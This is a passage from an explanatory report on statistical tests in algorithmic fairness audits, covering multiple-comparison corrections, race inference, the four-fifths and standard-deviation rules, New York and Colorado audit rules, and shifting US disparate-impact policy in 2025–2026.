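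A regulator who tests 34 fair insurers once each has an 83 per cent chance of accusing at least one, which is a reason to correct across firms as well. But that correction makes the verdict on one firm depend on the results for others. Suppose the ten p-values above came from ten banks. Benjamini-Hochberg would flag bank D, with a p-value of 0.021. If bank E's p-value had been 0.026 instead of 0.024, it would have flagged neither, although nothing about bank D had changed. A regulator can reasonably correct across firms when deciding whom to investigate, but would find it hard to defend a penalty on that basis.

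Evidence for Action argues against automatically correcting for multiple comparisons. Correction was designed for searches through large numbers of unlikely hypotheses, as in genetics, whereas researchers often have good reason to expect a disparity between particular racial groups. Evidence for Action adds that an analyst could make almost any racial difference non-significant by defining more and smaller subgroups. This is a serious problem for audits, because a firm that helps choose the tests could add more of them to make a disparity non-significant. An auditor can avoid this by naming a few main comparisons in advance, correcting only for those, and treating all others as exploratory.

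American courts have dealt with multiple comparisons in age discrimination cases. In *Rudolph Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), workers over 50 claimed that layoffs had hit them harder than they hit younger colleagues. According to the legal blog Schachtman Law, the trial court had excluded their statistician's analysis partly because he did not use a Bonferroni correction. The employer also argued that plaintiffs could "gerrymander" age groups until one produced a significant result. The appeals court allowed claims based on such subgroups and sent the statistical evidence back for reconsideration. It accepted that choosing groups to fit the data may invalidate significance tests, and pointed to checks such as whether the result holds for other age limits. Bonferroni would be too strict for groups such as "over 45" and "over 50" because they share most of their members.

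### Removing features and testing again

CryptoCredit repeats its test on the same people after each round of removals. The 5 per cent level does not give the error rate of the whole procedure, because the first round's results determine which hypotheses the second round tests.

Suppose ten features are real proxies and the test has 50 per cent power for each. The first round flags about five. The others remain because their statistics were below the threshold in this sample. If removing the flagged features barely changes those statistics, the second round will flag nothing and the procedure will stop with about five proxies still in the model. This clean result was almost guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the proxies are gone. If removing features does change the other statistics, as it will when features are correlated, each round adds another chance of wrongly removing a harmless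 feature.

The auditor can solve the selection problem by using one part of the data to choose which features to remove and a second, untouched part to test the final model once. Cherian and Candès suggest a similar split for finding groups with high error rates, using a regression tree to search the first part and computing the p-values on the second. Splitting the data reduces power, so a test with 80 per cent power on all the data has only about 51 per cent on half of it. The auditor must still correct for the number of tests in the second part.

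Training a model to close every measured gap between groups can be the same mistake an auditor makes by removing features. If the groups are so small that the uncertainty in each gap exceeds the gap itself, the model fits chance variation, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls "fairness overfitting". The paper's method, SAFER, penalises a gap during training only if it is larger than chance would explain. SAFER tests each group separately, and the paper describes a correction for multiple tests as a natural next step.

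### Selective reporting

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) study what happens when someone runs many tests and reports only the convenient results, which are usually the significant ones for a researcher and the non-significant ones for a firm. They trained a logistic regression to predict Americans' use of medical care and tested it on 134 yes-or-no attributes, including race. The table gives the racial gaps in percentage points.

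| Measure | Gap | 95% interval, uncorrected | Interval with Bonferroni for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

After the correction, only the demographic parity gap is significant. The paper's text says that the error rate gap also stays significant, but its own intervals show otherwise. Meding and Hagendorff recommend the correction as a defence against people who search for a group that looks mistreated. A firm could also use it to hide a gap, since most of the 134 attributes have nothing to do with discrimination law. If the auditor had named three attributes in advance, such as race, sex and age, the corrected interval for the error rate gap would run from −10.9 to −1.9 and the gap would still be significant.

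Correcting for multiple comparisons can't prevent someone from choosing the fairness measure that gives the result they want. Meding and Hagendorff applied 12 measures to race, and found bias against Black people with eight of them and against white people with the other four. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but fairness measures also give conflicting results when calculated for the whole population, because they are based on different definitions of fairness. In a simulation where the model was far more accurate for one group than the other, three measures, including demographic parity, showed no significant bias.

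Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend that auditors choose and justify the attributes and measures before analysing the data, and propose registering the plan publicly, as medical researchers do with trials. The plan would also need to cover versions of the model. If a bank trains five versions with the same real gap, and an audit on fresh data has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap in each, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one version passes. Correcting for five tests would raise that chance, because it makes the gap harder to detect in every version.

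## How fairness audits use the tests

An auditor who writes a plan in advance must start with the law, which determines what kind of gap counts and who must explain it. The main American statute on workplace discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Workers can sue under it for worse treatment because of a protected characteristic (*disparate treatment*) and for unjustified harm from a neutral-looking practice (*disparate impact*).

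The Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Tests for a gap in predictions are relevant mainly to the first step. The third step requires comparing two models on both accuracy and impact.

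The requirement of a "particular" practice limits what an auditor can usefully compare. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were non-white and most people in the other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough, because many things besides the employer's hiring practices could have produced the difference. An auditor of a model that screens CVs should therefore compare the people whose CVs entered the model with those it passed, rather than look only at who was eventually hired.

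### Finding out who belongs to each group

Many firms do not know their applicants' race. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking about it. Mortgages are the main exception, since lenders have to collect and report applicants' race. Auditors can therefore use recorded race for mortgage decisions, but they usually have to infer it for car loans and credit cards.

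In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European auditor can more easily test for gaps between sexes or age groups. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. The developer may use special-category data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must also limit re-use of the data, keep other parties from accessing them, record why they were necessary, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

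These conditions protect the people in the data but make auditing harder. An outside auditor counts as another party, so the developer may have to run the test itself or use encrypted testing like CryptoCredit's. Because the data must be deleted, next year's audit of a retrained model has to start by collecting the data again.

American regulators may soon have less data too. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, proposed to end the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. The proposal would rescind all six of the agency's reporting forms, including the EEO-1 that large private employers file every year (EEOC, 2026). According to the law firm Littler, a Colorado law requires employers there to report to the state from July 2027 even if the federal requirement ends, using the EEO-1 format as of 1 March 2026.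 These reports cover employees and not applicants, so regulators can use them to decide where to investigate, but they cannot replace the data needed to audit a hiring model.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

The usual way to infer race in American insurance and lending is to apply Bayes' rule to a person's name and neighbourhood. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) starts with the racial make-up of people with the same surname. It then multiplies the odds by how much more common the first name is in one group than in another, and does the same for the address. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If the first name is twice as common among Black people, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the neighbourhood, the odds that the person is Black become 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent.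 The multiplication assumes that first name, surname and address are unrelated within each group.

An auditor who assigns everyone to their most probable group will misclassify some people, and the effect on the measured gap depends on who they are. Suppose a bank approves 50 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants. Of the applicants the auditor labels Black, 80 per cent are Black and the rest are white. Of those the auditor labels white, 5 per cent are Black and the rest are white. If the mistakes are unrelated to approval, the bank approves 42 per cent of the first set and 49.5 per cent of the second, so the auditor measures a gap of 7.5 points when the true gap is 10.

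Mistakes can also enlarge the measured gap. For example, a bank might approve 450 of 900 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, so the true approval rates are again 50 and 40 per cent. Sixty of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the bank approves 18 of them. The other 40 live elsewhere and have higher incomes on average, and the bank approves 22 of them. If the method classifies only those 60 as Black and the other 40 as white, the measured rates are 50.2 per cent for white applicants and 30 per cent for Black applicants, and the gap roughly doubles.

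Auditors can avoid assigning each person a race by regressing approval on the person's probability of being Black. The slope equals the true gap if name and address are unrelated to approval among people of the same race. This method corrects the error in the first example but not in the second, where address is related to approval among Black people. The problem is hard to avoid in insurance and credit, because the address used to estimate race is also related to income.

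The regression's standard error also leaves out the uncertainty about each person's race, so a p-value based on inferred race is usually too small. An auditor can gauge the problem by running the same method on people whose race is known, such as mortgage applicants, and comparing the gap based on inferred race with the gap based on known race. The comparison is only a guide, since mortgage applicants differ from car loan applicants.

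### The four-fifths rule and the standard-deviation rule

American employment law has two common standards for judging a gap. One is the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The rule concerns the size of a gap and requires no significance test.

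The other standard comes from two Supreme Court decisions of 1977. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas, where 79.1 per cent of the population was Mexican-American. Over eleven years the county had summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. If it had chosen at random, the expected number would have been 688, with a standard deviation of

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) = 12

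The shortfall of 349 people was 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that with large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.046 and three to about 0.003, so the Court's standard is close to a significance test at the 5 per cent level or stricter.

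*Hazelwood School District v. United States* applied the same calculation to teachers in a suburb of St Louis. The district had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The share of Black teachers in the local labour market was 15.4 per cent including the city of St Louis and 5.7 per cent without it.

| Comparison population | Expected Black teachers | Observed | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
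| Including St Louis | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Excluding St Louis | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

The city had been trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, which may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Court sent the case back to decide which population to use, since the choice could determine the result. An auditor of a hiring model can avoid this problem by using the actual applicants, unless the employer's reputation has discouraged some people from applying.

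One case concerned jury selection under the Constitution and the other a pattern of intentional discrimination. Neither was about disparate impact, but lower courts have since used the calculation in disparate-impact cases. The four-fifths rule can flag a disparity that the two-standard-deviation rule does not, and vice versa, as these invented employers show.

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Two standard deviations |
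|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 0.96 | Adverse impact | Not significant |
| Large | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 2,250 of 5,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 5.0 | No adverse impact | Significant |

The small employer's result is weak evidence. If the true selection rate were 42.5 per cent for both sexes, samples of 20 men and 20 women would still break the four-fifths rule 53 per cent of the time. Chance is a very poor explanation for the large employer's gap, which left about 250 women without a place. The guidelines allow agencies to find adverse impact from a smaller gap that is both statistically and practically significant, and to disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

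The four-fifths ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a model passes 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But the model rejects 2 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, so women are five times as likely to be rejected. The significance test gives the same result whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. An auditor should report both the number of standard deviations and the size of the gap, preferably with an interval, because neither standard measures what the other does.

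### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an employer that relies on an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor examine the tool at least once a year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the most selected group's rate to get an *impact ratio*, which is the four-fifths rule's calculation without its threshold. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

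The law does not require a significance test or a confidence interval, and it sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a claim under other laws.

If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. In the earlier example, the two groups' predictions had the same average but a different spread. Half of each group would score above the median, so the impact ratio would be 1, although the model refused 2.3 per cent of one group and 15.9 per cent of the other.

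Auditors may leave any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data out of the ratios, though they must still publish its size and rate. The rule makes little statistical sense. An auditor may omit a group of 900 people from an audit of 50,000 applicants, though that group is large enough to measure precisely, but must publish a ratio for a group of 10 in an audit of 500, where one more selection would raise the rate by 10 percentage points. The city also forbids auditors to infer race from names, so they depend on applicants who volunteer the information. If people who decline to answer fare differently from those who answer, the ratio will be wrong, and no significance test would reveal the error.

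Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so a missing report does not prove a violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. An employer whose tool has a low impact ratio has a reason not to publish it, so the published ratios probably make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

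### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado went much further towards specifying a test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarizes a law that forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through outside data or predictive models. In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a rule to implement the law for life insurance, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. It covers insurers that supplement traditional information, such as medical history, with "external" data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership.

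Under section 5 of the draft, the insurer uses BIFSG to infer race and sort all applicants into four groups, Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white. The draft does not specify whether to use probabilities or assign each person to a single group. In the first example above, that choice determined whether the gap was 10 points or 7.5. A true gap of 6 points would shrink to 4.5 in the same way, falling below the 5-point threshold in the next part of the test.

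**Approvals (section 6).** The insurer fits a logistic regression of approval on three indicators, for Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander applicants, with white applicants as the baseline. It may control for the type and size of the policy, and for age, gender and tobacco use. If no indicator has a p-value below 0.05, the test ends. If any does, the insurer converts its coefficient into an average marginal effect, and goes on to section 8 only if this gap in approval probability is at least 5 percentage points.

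The 5-point threshold prevents a large insurer from failing because of a trivial gap, but it also limits the test's power. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the observed gap will fall below 5 about half the time, even with unlimited data. For a small insurer, the significance test is the main obstacle to detecting a gap. If an insurer approves 90 per cent of white applicants and 85 per cent of Black applicants, and 70 per cent of its applicants are white and 4 per cent are Black, it needs about 420 Black applicants, or more than 10,000 applicants in all, for the significance test to have 80 per cent power. Under the draft, a smaller sample counts as a pass, whereas an equivalence test would treat it as inconclusive.

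**Premiums (section 7).** For people who buy a policy, the insurer runs a linear regression of the premium per $1,000 of cover, with the same controls. The significance test compares each minority group with white customers, but in the second stage the insurer checks whether the group's premium is at least 5 per cent above the average for all policies, which includes the group's own. If Hispanic customers held half of the policies and paid 8 per cent more than white customers, they would pay only 3.8 per cent more than the average, and the insurer would pass.

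Approvals and premiums involve six significance tests, and the draft has no correction for multiple comparisons. If the tests were independent, a fair insurer would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false rejection, though many false rejections would fall below the 5 per cent or 5-point threshold. The insurer also repeats the tests every year on an accumulating set of records. This gives a small firm's tests more power over time but adds chances of a false rejection.

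Under section 8 of the draft, an insurer that fails either test has to find the responsible variables. It fits one regression with all its external and traditional variables, and a second with the race indicators added. If the coefficient on an external variable shows "any difference" between the two, that variable is considered unfairly discriminatory and the insurer must remedy it.

This is a coefficient-shift test without a standard error or a minimum shift size. Estimated shifts are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every external variable would fail. In the approvals test, logistic coefficients can also shift even if a variable is unrelated to race.

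Section 8 can also miss a real proxy. Suppose an insurer charges $1.00 per $1,000 of cover, plus 20 cents for customers who do not own their home. A tenth of its customers are Black and the rest are white. Sixty per cent of the Black customers and 30 per cent of the white customers are non-owners. Black customers therefore pay $1.12 on average, 5.1 per cent above the overall average of $1.066, so the insurer fails section 7 if it has enough data. But home ownership fully determines the premiums. Its coefficient in the regression is 20 cents whether or not race is included, and the coefficient on race is zero. There is therefore nothing to remedy under section 8, even if home ownership has no relation to mortality and the insurer chose it to deter Black customers.

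This is because the regressions use the insurer's own price as the outcome, as in the Illinois study, rather than whether customers died. To test whether home ownership stands in for race as a predictor of mortality, the insurer would have to use deaths as the outcome, which in life insurance requires many years of records.

### The actuaries' objections

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the aim of the draft but objected to both of its statistical tests. In its letter, it noted that p-values tend to be small in very large samples, and that a small insurer may have too few applicants of each race for any difference to be significant. The first objection has limited force because the 5-point threshold already excludes small gaps. The second is right, and the draft contained no procedure for insurers with too little data.

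Commenting on section 8, the Academy wrote that adding any variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients, because the regression estimates them jointly. It did not recommend a threshold for an acceptable change but offered to help the regulator set one. The objection is sound against a test that counts "any difference", but not against using coefficient shifts in general, because a correct standard error and a minimum size would rule out most chance and trivial shifts.

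The Academy also noted that insurers can reach different conclusions depending on how they apply BIFSG, for instance whether they use the 2010 or the 2020 census. It questioned why the first two tests could not control for health history. If one group has more untreated illness, a gap in approvals may reflect an insurer's ordinary medical rules rather than its external data. A regulator could reasonably leave health out of the first screening to avoid excusing a disparity too early, but the insurer would then need a chance to explain the gap. Section 8 includes medical variables, but an insurer gets no credit under it if the gap disappears once those variables are in the regression.

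Insurers later proposed their own version of the rule through a trade association. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the proposal's flexibility on how to infer race, and suggested requiring action only on variables that "materially" contribute to a disparity. It doubted that there would be enough data from Colorado for a regression, because life insurance is voluntary and there are fewer policies than for car or home insurance.

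### Whether the Colorado rule is in force

Colorado has not adopted the testing rule. A separate rule, Regulation 10-1-1, requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in an annual report. Because there was no test to describe, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2024) waived that part of the report for December 2024, and a reissue in October 2025 extended the waiver to December 2025.

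According to the legal blog InsureReinsure, the regulator extended Regulation 10-1-1 beyond life insurers to car and health insurers, effective 15 October 2025, and the rule still requires a documented description of testing for unfair discrimination. The regulator reissued the bulletin again on 10 June 2026. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the compliance firm ResourcePro, the waiver now covers all three kinds of insurance and lasts until the state adopts testing rules for each. Insurers must still govern their models and guard against unfair discrimination, but they can choose which statistics to use.

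### New York's insurance guidance

The New York State Department of Financial Services took a looser approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. It expects insurers to assess their models before using them, regularly afterwards and whenever they change them materially. The assessment resembles the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The insurer first checks whether the model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer must change the model unless there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the effect. Even with such an explanation, the insurer must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs.

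The letter lists statistics insurers might use, including ratios of approval rates, odds ratios for refusal, marginal effects, differences between average scores measured in standard deviations, and z- and t-tests. It also suggests using tools such as regression coefficients to find "drivers of disparity". It does not set a significance level or a maximum gap. Insurers can therefore choose a method that suits their models and data, but two insurers with the same disparity can reach opposite conclusions. An insurer could also report only the most favourable statistic.

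### How lenders look for proxies

Lenders' compliance teams usually start with the same ratios and differences in average scores, using recorded race for mortgages and inferred race for other loans. To examine a single feature, they can measure how well it predicts group membership and whether it still predicts default within each group, as the FTC did with credit scores and insurance claims. A feature that predicts default in the whole population but not within any group adds only information about group membership.

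Legal scholars also compare coefficients. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) imagines a bank that is forbidden to refuse loans because of marital status. Its model instead uses whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint bank accounts they have. Each variable explains half of the variation in the probability of default, and together they explain all of it. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all of the variation and the contributions of the other two variables fall to zero, so Fagan calls them proxies.

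In a linear regression, the example would not work as described, because marital status would be an exact combination of the two features. The regression would then have no unique solution, as in Tschantz's example of identical features, and the software might drop marital status and keep the other two.

Fagan's main proposal avoids that problem by comparing whole models. Suppose the bank drops both features and instead uses an applicant's history of military service, which is unrelated to marital status in this example. If the new model predicts default equally well and lends to more divorced people, the bank should use it. A lender should remove a proxy whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. Where removal would reduce accuracy, legislators could cap the model's total "proxy power". Fagan would leave the burden of finding the better model with the people suing, provided they have access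 to the data.

The proposal still needs statistical tests. Fagan writes that lending to "just one more divorcee" would make the new model less disparate. But one extra loan could result from changing the random seed, and a test can show only that any loss of accuracy is probably within some margin. A court would need to know that margin and how many alternative models the parties tried before finding the one they presented.

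### An audit of language models in hiring

If an employer uses a language model to score CVs, an auditor can choose the applicant's apparent race and sex instead of inferring them. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score about 361,000 invented CVs. They used names to signal race and sex, and randomised them along with work experience, education and skills, so apparent race and sex were unrelated to qualifications.

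Because names are assigned at random, auditors don't have to decide which controls are legitimate. A regression of the score on indicators for Black men, Black women and white women, with white men as the baseline, estimates the average effect of each kind of name. An and colleagues found that women scored higher than men with similar qualifications and Black men scored lower. They estimate that such differences would change a candidate's chance of an interview by about 1 to 3 percentage points if an employer interviewed everyone above a certain score.

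Gaps of 1 to 3 points would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. If half of the white men and 47 per cent of the Black men were above the cut-off, the ratio would be 0.94. But with about 90,000 CVs in each of the four groups, even a 1-point gap would be more than four standard deviations from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether such a small gap matters depends on how many employers use the same model, because someone who applies only to firms that use it would face the same disadvantage at each one.

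The pattern also shows why auditors should test combinations of characteristics. An audit of race alone would average the lower scores of Black men with the higher scores of Black women and could find almost nothing. An audit under Local Law 144 would reveal the difference because its ratios cover combinations of race and sex.

The result applies only to the names, instructions and model versions tested, and the developers have since replaced those versions. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the order of the applicants mattered as much as their names, which is a reason to randomise the order and wording as well. An auditor who reuses a CV with several names also has to treat its versions as one cluster, or compare them in pairs, because they share the same qualifications.

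### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, a large racial gap in an American audit could lead to a federal investigation even without evidence of intent to discriminate. The government has been withdrawing from that approach since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact that July. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. In December, the Justice Department dropped it from its Title VI rules, which cover organisations that receive federal money.

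In employment, the largest change came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines, were unconstitutional. The office argued that liability for unequal results pushes employers to decide by race, so disparate impact should be used only to uncover intentional discrimination. Under this view, employers can defend a practice much more easily, because it need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* lists aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores among the tools that employers can use on this basis. A worker must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal results and that an equally effective alternative exists.

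If courts accepted this reading, a four-fifths ratio or a two-standard-deviation gap would be much weaker evidence. A worker would need evidence closer to what other fairness tests provide, such as a comparison of applicants who are alike on every job-related factor, or a second model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap.

Courts do not have to accept the DOJ opinion. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Title VII has not changed, and Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, reports that workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims. An employer that stopped auditing would save money now but might have no records to defend against such a claim.

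The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect on the day of the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be related to the job. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but not the court decisions behind the standard-deviation rule. New York City's impact ratio would also remain because it is part of the city's own rules.

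### State law

States, by contrast, were increasingly regulating AI, Levy (2026) reported in June in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, six months after the president had warned them not to. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and how it responded to the results are all relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. An employer that tested once, found a gap and did nothing would therefore have created evidence against itself. The regulations do not prescribe a statistic.

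Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was separate from its insurance law, required developers and users of AI to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, with compliance due from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing less on the technology itself and more on its results.

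The state was still writing the detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date firms must comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. The newest proposal for insurers comes from Connecticut. In *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December that the state wants insurers to keep testing their systems after introducing them, and to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

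### Acting on a failed audit

The changes a firm makes after finding a gap can create new legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the department lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. A significant gap satisfies only the first step of such a case, so the department would also have needed evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that a better alternative existed.

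The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, a bank that retrained its model solely to narrow a racial gap could face a claim from applicants harmed by the change. It would have a stronger defense if it had searched for alternatives before using the model on anyone, and had chosen one because it predicted repayment as well while relying less on a proxy. The order of events matters here, as it does in the statistics, because a bank that fixes its criteria before testing several candidate models can explain its choice to a court without having taken anything away from people already approved.
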